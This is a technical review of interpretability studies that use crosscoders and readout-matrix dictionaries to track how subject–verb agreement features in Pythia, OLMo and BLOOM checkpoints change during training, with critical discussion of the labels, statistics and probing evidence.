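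Ge and colleagues took their sentences from data that Marks and colleagues released with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). That paper reports that the circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase and across a relative clause share over 85 per cent of their features. The prepositional-phrase latents in Pythia-160M may therefore also help with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". Ge and colleagues tested such sentences but describe individual latents only for prepositional phrases.

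### Pythia-1B: from word endings to kinds of noun

Bayazit and colleagues ran their attribution on 3,577 BLiMP items and labelled the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint of the Pythia-1B triplet. The three lists contain 24 distinct latents out of a possible 30, so the most influential latents change a great deal during training. The four below illustrate the trend that the paper reports. Each number is the latent's RelIE, the share of its total effect that falls at that checkpoint.

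| Latent | Label | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The word ending *-ans* | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as *performance* | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model can use an ending such as *-ans* to recognize a plural without having a general representation of plural nouns. Latent 10523 is broader, since it covers both *people* and *students*, which share no ending. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model relies first on particular tokens and later on grammatical classes.

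The late preposition latent fits the test items well because in "The granddaughters of every customer don't", the word *of* indicates that *customer* is not the subject. The order also matches Pythia-160M, where latents for describing phrases appeared after those for plural nouns. The separately trained crosscoder for the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens also has a latent for prepositions and similar words (2139), and its effect occurs only at the final checkpoint.

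Nine of the 24 latents are specific to the final checkpoint, although accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens. The model could strengthen its preference for the correct verb, or compute that preference differently, without a change in accuracy. The nine late latents only partly fit the reported trend. Three respond to prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, and plural nouns in technical writing. Another three respond to names, which may matter because a name usually takes a singular verb. Two respond to newlines, and one has no label.

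The newline latents are puzzling because the published test items are single sentences without line breaks. A latent that doesn't fire on a sentence has no effect there, so these latents must also fire on something other than newlines. Their labels describe the passages that activate them most strongly, which may be a poor guide to what they do in the agreement task.

Some word-specific latents lose their importance and later regain it. Latent 3852, for *man*, has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the first, middle and last checkpoints. Latent 7489, for *woman*, has a similar but weaker pattern.

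The pairwise crosscoders also weaken the claim that the model learns word endings first and classes only later. Their RelIE is a single number, the later checkpoint's share of the effect.

| Label | Latent | Checkpoints compared | Later checkpoint's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular plural nouns | 3811 | 128M, 1B | 1.00 |
| Regular plural nouns for groups of people | 12677 | 1B, 4B | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns related to HTML or code | 14546 | 1B, 4B | 1.00 |
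| Plural nouns related to HTML or code | 12108 | 4B, 286B | 0.98 |

By 1 billion tokens, the model already had a general latent for regular plurals. Latent 12677 covers plural nouns for people and matters only at 1 billion tokens, whereas the triplet's latent for such nouns has most of its effect at 4 billion. Plural nouns related to code seem to become important twice, by 4 billion tokens and again by 286 billion. Either these latents really differ in ways their labels don't show, or the crosscoders have split lasting features among several latents, which their L1 penalty does not discourage.

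The annotated list may also make the change after 4 billion tokens look larger than it was. Bayazit and colleagues plotted the RelIE of up to 100 latents, and the most important ones were mainly shared between the last two checkpoints, as expected given the checkpoints' similar accuracy. The annotated list includes only one such latent, 11987, and it has no label.

### OLMo-1B: early classes and late newlines

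The OLMo-1B list contains 23 latents, and some of them reverse the expected order.

| Latent | Label | 4B tokens | 33B tokens | 3,048B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 675 | Regular plural nouns | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15961 | Nouns formed with endings such as *-ance* and *-ion* | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 702 | Plural nouns after words such as *most* | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 10692 | Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
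| 9908 | Nouns and the main words of noun phrases | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9230 | The noun endings *-s* and *-es* | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 3515 | Newlines | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 6319 | Newlines | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Latent 9908 supports the trend, because it covers nouns of every kind and matters only from 33 billion tokens onward. Latent 15961 seems to contradict the trend, because its label describes nouns derived from verbs and other words, yet its whole effect occurs at 4 billion tokens. The similar latent in Pythia-1B has 82 per cent of its effect at the final checkpoint and 18 per cent at 4 billion tokens.

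Bayazit and colleagues write that OLMo may retain latents for surface details, such as newlines and suffixes, more strongly than Pythia does. Latent 3515, which responds to newlines, fits this description because it matters at all three checkpoints. But two other newline latents matter only at the last checkpoint, and the suffix latent 9230 has no effect at 4 billion tokens. OLMo therefore seems to start using some surface details for agreement after it has begun to use broader classes.

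Even so, the early latents do not show that OLMo lost anything. Latents 675 and 10692 have the same description, but each has its entire effect at a different checkpoint. If OLMo had a feature for regular plurals at 4 billion tokens, it is unlikely to have dropped it and learned an unrelated one by 33 billion. The crosscoder probably split one feature across the two latents, and another latent could have taken over from 15961 in the same way. The cut-off that sets small effects to zero may also partly explain the shares of exactly 0 and 1.

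The label of latent 15961 is also ambiguous, because it mentions both a grammatical class and the endings by which the annotators recognized that class. If the latent responds to the endings rather than the class, its early importance fits the trend after all.

### BLOOM-1B: latents shared between languages

In BLOOM-1B, Bayazit and colleagues find that latents for particular languages give way to latents shared by several. The clearest support comes from a pairwise crosscoder that compares the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens on 4,760 English and French sentences from CLAMS. Of the six latents specific to the earlier checkpoint, four respond only to French and one only to English. Of the eight specific to the later checkpoint, three have no label and the other five each respond to at least four languages. Latent 9813, for example, detects the equivalents of *who* and *that*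 in five languages, including Arabic.

The triplet starts at 6 billion tokens, so it misses this change. Its own list gives a more mixed picture:

| Latent | Label | Languages | 6B tokens | 55B tokens | 341B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7122 | Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 10388 | Plural nouns | Six, including Hindi and Arabic | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 15248 | The word *that* | English | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
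| 12525 | The concept of a boss | Five, including Hindi | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 12140 | Relative pronouns | Five, including Arabic | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The English main-verb latent fades as the account predicts, but so does a plural-noun latent that covers six languages. The English-only latent for *that* keeps nearly a quarter of its effect at the end, alongside the shared latent for relative pronouns. Much of the consolidation in these lists therefore happens before 6 billion tokens.

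Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the latent for *boss* ranks highly because the noun is common in their test data. The *-ans* and *-ists* latents in Pythia could rank highly for the same reason, if many of the BLiMP subjects have those endings.

To measure sharing more directly, Bayazit and colleagues found the ten most influential latents for each of six languages on MultiBLiMP and counted how many each pair of languages had in common. For number agreement, the overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, fell slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was much higher at 341 billion. They saw the same dip for person and gender agreement. They do not explain it, and a count based on ten latents can fall just because one latent moves from tenth place to eleventh. All the counts come from the same crosscoder, so finding the dip on several tasks does not establish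 that it would appear with another training seed.

The overlap at 341 billion tokens is larger, but its meaning is unclear. The annotated English and French lists share nine latents specific to this checkpoint, each with a RelIE of at least 0.90 there. Two of the nine respond to punctuation, and the other seven have no label. The lists share only three other latents, two for punctuation and one for the start of a clause after a punctuation mark.

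The unlabelled latents might represent shared grammar that is hard to describe. Or they might fire on most sentences in any language, which would put them on both lists whatever the task. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model tended to behave this way. Recounting the overlap without the most frequently active latents, or comparing it with the overlap for an unrelated task, would help separate the two explanations.

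Hindi and Arabic share fewer latents with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues attribute most of Hindi's overlap to latents for punctuation and parentheses. In their annotated Hindi list, 16 of the 18 latents respond only to Hindi. The other two, 2598 and 14020, also appear in the English and French lists and are unlabeled in all three.

BLOOM appears to represent Hindi grammar despite the low overlap. The Hindi-only latents include markers of possession, negation and completed action, and several still matter at 341 billion tokens. One of them (643) detects the beginnings of verbs, before the part that shows the subject's number. The labels of the Hindi-only latents are more clearly grammatical than those of the late latents that English and French share.

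Bayazit and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Hindi and Arabic have their own scripts and more complex agreement systems. A Hindi verb, for example, can agree with either its subject or its object, depending on aspect (whether the action is complete or ongoing). Both languages also have little training data, with Arabic making up about 5 per cent of the total and Hindi 2 per cent. In the crosscoder for the last two checkpoints, Arabic shares more latents with the other languages than Hindi does, although Hindi is related to English and Arabic is not. This suggests that the amount of data matters more than family relationship, but two languages are too few to separate the effect of data from the effects of script and grammar.

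### How reliable the labels and lists are

Bayazit and colleagues labelled the latents themselves, describing what each one responded to based on the passages that activated it most strongly. They also scored how well the passages fitted the description and how complex the latent's behaviour was, each from 0 to 1. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translation tools and had at least one native speaker check the result.

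The annotators labeled the latents without seeing RelIE values, so they could not adjust a label to suit the checkpoint at which a latent mattered. But the paper gives no measure of agreement between annotators, and its tables leave out both scores. If the main claim is right, latents with a larger share of their effect at the final checkpoint should have higher complexity scores, so those scores would allow a direct test of it.

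The wording of the labels can affect the apparent trend. One table describes latent 3852 as responding to the token *man*, including in *manned aircraft*, which makes it a spelling latent. Another describes it as responding to the singular noun *man*. The group names in the tables can also mislead, and the RelIE values are a better guide. An English latent in BLOOM with shares of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.26 counts as specific to the first checkpoint, while a Hindi latent with shares of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 counts as shared by all three.

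Missing labels limit the interpretation of BLOOM more than that of Pythia or OLMo. In the Pythia and OLMo triplets, four latents on each list have no label, and the interpretation would change little if those latents turned out to be important. In BLOOM, five of the six latents specific to the final checkpoint on the CLAMS list and eight of the ten on the English MultiBLiMP list have no label, so the labels provide little information about what BLOOM acquires late in training.

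Lists of latents also leave out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a forum post about Gemma 2 2B, describes a circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Removing the SAE reconstruction errors from this circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers was enough to recover it. In the checkpoint crosscoders, the omitted part is probably largest at the end of training, where reconstruction raises the loss most.

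Each crosscoder also covers a single middle layer. If training moved plural detection in Pythia-1B from layer 8 to layer 10, a plural latent in the layer 8 crosscoder would fade even though the model still detected plurals. Fitting one dictionary to several layers as well as several checkpoints could reveal the move, but three layers at three checkpoints would require nine encoders and nine decoders.

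All the RelIE values come from subject–verb agreement, which Bayazit and colleagues also used to choose the checkpoints. A latent that loses its effect on agreement may still help with other predictions. For example, the *-ans* latent could remain useful for completing names long after the model has developed better ways to recognize a plural subject. Applying the same attribution to other tasks would show whether such latents lose their importance altogether.

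## The same method applied to the output weights

The attribution scores in the last two sections depend on the readout matrix, which the model multiplies by its last hidden state to make a prediction. Training changes this matrix along with the rest of the model, but activation crosscoders do not cover it. He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the readout matrix, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B.

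### From activations to readout rows

The readout has one row for each vocabulary token, with as many entries as the hidden state. A token's logit is the dot product of its row w with the hidden state h:

logit of token v = h · wᵥ

Each training example is one vocabulary token's row of the output weight matrix at every checkpoint, whereas an activation crosscoder uses the activations for a word in a sentence at every checkpoint. In Pythia-160M, the token *dogs* gives 32 vectors of 768 numbers, one per checkpoint, and the whole vocabulary gives 50,304 examples. Fitting the crosscoder therefore requires only the checkpoint weights, and it covers tokens too rare to appear in a text sample.

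The method loses context, because a token has the same row whatever it means in a sentence. The same group's *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which fits an SAE to the readout of a single model, gives the example of *bug*, whose one row covers both insects and software defects. A readout latent stands for a group of tokens whose scores move together. He et al. expect such groups because each prediction error in training pulls the row of the actual next token towards the hidden state and pushes all the other rows away, so many rows drift along shared directions.

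Before fitting, the researchers subtract the average row from every row at each checkpoint. This does not change the predicted probabilities, because subtracting the same vector u from every row changes every logit by the same amount, −h · u. They then divide each checkpoint's rows by a single number, so that checkpoints with larger weights do not dominate the loss.

These two steps leave the scale of each readout column ambiguous. Just before the readout, the model multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If we double the gain and offset for one entry and halve the matching column of the readout, every logit stays the same but the readout's rows change. A readout latent's norm curve can therefore change because training shifted scale between the gain and the readout, without affecting the output.

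### What a decoder norm means for the readout

The encoders, gate and penalty follow Ge and colleagues, so each token has one value z per latent, shared across checkpoints. The gate determines the checkpoints at which the latent is active for that token. At checkpoint k, an active latent i adds zDᵢᵏ to the token's row and therefore z(h · Dᵢᵏ) to the token's logit, apart from the overall scale that the normalization removed.

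Suppose a latent has a shared value of 3 for *dogs* and 1 for *herds*, and a hidden state extends 2 units in the latent's decoder direction. With a decoder norm of 0.1, the latent raises the logit of *dogs* by 0.6 and that of *herds* by 0.2. With a norm of 0.5, the increases are 3.0 and 1.0. For a given hidden state, the decoder norm determines how much the latent changes its tokens' logits. An activation latent's norm is not linked to the output this directly. As before, only the shape of a norm curve is meaningful.

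### How well the dictionaries fit

| Model | Latents | Explained variance | Latents active per row | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 0.920 | 286 | 1.17% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.861 | 517 | 2.10% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.808 | 742 | 2.26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32,768 | 0.853 | 558 | 1.70% |

None of the four dictionaries has a dead latent, but their percentages make them look sparser than they are. Reconstructing a 768-entry Pythia-160M row takes 286 latents, whereas the Pythia-160M crosscoders of Ge and colleagues use about 47 to 64 for activations of the same length. He and colleagues also measure the fit on the rows they trained on, since they fit the whole vocabulary. The Pythia-160M dictionary has 1.21 billion weights, almost as many as the 1.24 billion numbers it reconstructs, so a high explained variance is weaker evidence here than on new data.

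They also held out eight Pythia checkpoints, instead of rows, and built an encoder and decoder for each by interpolating between those of the neighbouring checkpoints. With a Pythia-160M dictionary of 8,192 latents, explained variance stayed within 0.011 of its value on fitted checkpoints. But interpolating the raw rows did even better. The eight checkpoints also start at step 10,000, when the readout changes slowly, so the test does not cover the early period when it changes fastest.

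Replacing the original readout with the reconstructed one at the end of training raises next-token loss by 0.23 for Pythia-1B and 0.35 for Pythia-6.9B. The top prediction stays the same about 70 per cent of the time. With the 8,192-latent dictionary, the loss rises by 3.76, even though the dictionary explains 77.6 per cent of the variance. The effect on predictions is least stable before step 2,000.

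That smaller joint dictionary, which uses about 204 active latents per row, is also the one compared with separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to the released files for *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution*, 32 separate SAEs of the same width range from an explained variance of 0.729 with 1,150 active latents at step 0 to 0.824 with 924 at the final step. The joint dictionary comes close to this explained variance with about a fifth as many active latents. But an SAE that uses 1,150 latents to describe 768 numbers barely compresses them. The separate SAEs had the same penalty weight as the joint dictionary and a third as many passes over the data, and they were probably poorly tuned for this comparison. A fairer test would raise their penalty until they used about 200 latents.

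He and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which approximates all rows with one shared set of directions. In Pythia-1B, PCA would need about 1,360 to 1,660 of the 2,048 possible components at each checkpoint to match the dictionary. The two methods do not have equal budgets, because PCA uses the same components for every token while the dictionary picks about 517 of its 24,576 latents for each one. The result still shows that the readout is not confined to a small subspace.

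### When the readout reorganizes

To find out when the readout changes most, He and colleagues compare neighbouring checkpoints on six measures:

- the change in latents' decoder norms
- the change in how often latents are active
- the rotation of decoder directions
- the change in how closely those directions match their final ones
- the turnover among the strongest latents
- the number of latents that reach their peak

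The reorganization score is the geometric mean of six measures, each summed over windows in which the step number roughly triples and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is high only where all six measures are high. If five measures are at 0.9 and one is at 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.43, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary average.

Six unrelated curves could still overlap by chance and produce a high score. The null test therefore shifts each measure's curve along the training axis by its own random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This keeps the shape of each curve but breaks the alignment between them. The researchers repeat the shifts 200 times and select the window whose real score most exceeds the scores from the shifted curves. They also repeat the selection on 400 random resamples of the latents.

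| Model | Selected window (steps) | Share of training | p | Resamples with the same window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512 to about 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512 to about 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512 to about 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000 to 28,000 | 1–3% | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

With 200 shifts, the lowest possible p value is 0.005, which means no shifted version matched the real score. In OLMo-2-7B, about 23 of the 200 shifted versions reached the real score. OLMo's window barely changes when different latents are sampled, but random shifts often align the six measures at least as closely as the real data does, so the evidence for a distinct reorganization in OLMo is weak.

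The p-value of 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B also needs caution, because He and colleagues seem to compute p separately for each window, and the Pythia schedule has 24 overlapping windows. The agreement across models and dictionaries is more persuasive. Of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different widths, penalties and seeds, 20 give the same window and the other gives the one that starts at step 1,000. The share of persistent latents, by contrast, rises from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent when the penalty weight is raised from 0.3 to 1.8 in Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 latents.

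The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the window's edges can be located, since the window overlaps only two of the gaps between them. Measured without a dictionary, the largest movement occurs slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512. Few latents peak inside the window. Most early latents peak between steps 16 and 128 and then weaken during the window.

To see what the rows acquire in this period, the researchers trained probes to recognize 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 0.50 (chance) at initialization to 0.87 at the end. All 35 categories became recognizable by step 1,000, and 33 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Keeping variants such as *dog* and *Dog* in the same half of the data lowered the final median to 0.84 but hardly changed the timing.

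### Subject number in the hidden states

After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives *is* a higher score than *are*. If we multiply the same hidden state by the final checkpoint's readout, *are* scores higher. He et al. call this a readout swap. The hidden state stays fixed, so any change in the prediction comes from the readout.

They also trained linear probes to tell from the last hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. The table compares the probes at step 512 with the model's own readout and the best readout from another intermediate checkpoint.

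| Model and sentence type | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, simple phrase | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, varied phrases | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B, simple phrase | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
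| Pythia-6.9B, varied phrases | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

At step 512, the hidden states encode subject number almost perfectly, while the models choose the correct verb at or below chance. The probes had to generalize to unseen nouns, and in the Pythia-6.9B check on simple phrases, probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance. The model's accuracy of 0.22 probably means it matches the verb to the nearest noun, such as *senators* in "The author that admires the senators". For the phrase sentences, the model's own accuracy has risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

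The hidden states probably had to change as well as the readout. In the swaps, no readout from a later intermediate checkpoint decoded the hidden states from step 512, though one should have if those states had lacked only a mature readout. The states seem to encode subject number in a direction that these readouts do not use to separate *are* from *is*.

Ordinary next-token prediction gives more direct evidence of a lagging readout. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowers Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 for those from step 512. But English makes up only 2.3 per cent of the scored tokens. For English at step 256, the step-1,000 readout raises the loss by 0.73, and even the best readout lowers it by only 0.05. The large average gain comes mostly from languages in other scripts, which are rare in Pythia's training data.

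The final readout does help with agreement at step 1,000, raising Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. To test why, He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible (orthogonal Procrustes alignment). This rotation preserves the angles between rows, so the gain should have survived if it came from a better arrangement of the rows relative to one another. Accuracy fell to 0.566, well below the original readout's 0.800. The gain therefore depends on the exact directions of the final rows. The rotation itself may also have lowered accuracy, because it fits more than 50,000 rows at once and can misplace the few that matter for agreement.

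Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, warn against inferring too much from a probe that outperforms the model's answers. In a version of their counterexample adapted to subject-verb agreement, the logit of *is* is always 0, while that of *are* is −1 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones. The model always chooses *is* and scores 50 per cent, yet the subject's number can be read perfectly from its logits. They tested for lost information in Pythia-1.4B by comparing a decoder trained on the hidden state with one trained on the candidate logits, using a task in which the model must recall which item goes with which name. On the final checkpoint's errors, the two decoders did about equally well. At step 1,000 both were close to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence about early training.

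*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measures how well the model's answer score ranks examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four task families, this measure rises from 0.57 at step 1,000 to 0.90 at the end for Pythia-6.9B, and from 0.52 to 0.91 for Pythia-12B. Probes reach at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onward. A constant preference for one answer cannot explain the gap between the probes and the answer scores, because it does not change the ranking. The study did not probe the models at step 0, so it does not show whether they had to learn the information.

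### Changing the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues tested whether the readout's speed of learning affects these dates by training models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three runs shared initial weights and data order and differed only in the readout's learning rate.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which latents peak | Step of greatest norm change | Final validation loss |
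|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times baseline | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Baseline | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4 times baseline | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |

Each fourfold increase moved the median peak one checkpoint earlier. In the slowest run, hidden states from step 256 worked best with the readout from step 512, which lowered their loss by 0.91, and this gain remained after alignment. In the fastest run, every checkpoint's own readout was best. The models caught up with a probe for the next token's frequency by step 1,024 in the baseline and fast runs and by step 2,048 in the slow run. Halving the warmup did not change the timing of the latents.

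This is the strongest evidence that the readout's learning rate influences when information reaches the output, because the researchers changed it directly. But there was only one run per setting, and the readout holds about 42 per cent of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. The probe concerned token frequency, so the runs do not show that a faster readout brings agreement forward. Anyone reusing the checkpoints will need to check which runs they have, because the model card by He, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Readout recipe-control models (31M, 4 matched arms)*, lists a run with a longer warmup that the paper excludes. That run never reached its peak learning rate.

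### What this means for early attribution scores

Bayazit and colleagues measure a latent's indirect effect through each checkpoint's own log probabilities, so the effect passes through that checkpoint's readout. If setting a latent to zero changes the final hidden state by Δh, the effect on agreement is

IE = Δh · (w_wrong − w_correct)

Suppose that removing a plural latent shifts the final hidden state by 2 units in the same direction at an early and a late checkpoint. If the output-weight rows for *is* and *are* differ by 0.1 in that direction at the early checkpoint and by 1.0 at the late one, the effects on the logit difference are 0.2 and 2.0. The early checkpoint then gets only 9 per cent of the latent's RelIE, although the latent changes the hidden state equally at both. A low early attribution score may therefore reflect undeveloped output weights rather than an unused latent.

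This is an inference from how the score works, and none of these studies has shown that it happens. Chance-level accuracy does not establish it. In the example where the model always chose *is*, the logit of *are* still depended on the subject, so a latent for plural subjects could have a large effect on the logit difference. The inference applies mainly to checkpoints before or inside the reorganization window, including the first 11 in the schedule of Ge and colleagues and the 1-billion-token Pythia checkpoint (about step 512) in the triplet of Bayazit and colleagues. Some latents, such as the one for *-ans*, already have more than half their RelIE at that Pythia checkpoint, so the readout cannot have suppressed every early effect.

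A readout swap could test the inference. A researcher would run an early checkpoint twice, once normally and once with the latent set to zero, and save both final hidden states. From their difference, they would compute the latent's effect with the checkpoint's own readout and with those of later checkpoints, after rescaling the readouts so that longer rows do not inflate every effect. If the effect grew much more with the later readouts than the effects of randomly chosen latents of similar strength did, the early readout had been masking it. Repeating the test with aligned readouts would show whether the result depends on the coordinate frame, as it did for agreement accuracy.

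If the effect stayed small under every readout, the cause could lie in the layers between the latent and the readout. Steering experiments, which add a vector to the activations, suggest that these layers matter too, but the results conflict. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's activations towards the correct answer, they repaired 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. Xun pushed along the probe's direction and found no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, including most late ones. The size of the push may explain some of the difference, since Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector half as long as the hidden state and Xun's main test added one of length 1. In both experiments the push passed through the later layers as well as the readout, so neither separates their effects. Comparing the size of Δh across checkpoints would help separate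 them, because a latent that barely changes the final hidden state has lost its influence before the readout.
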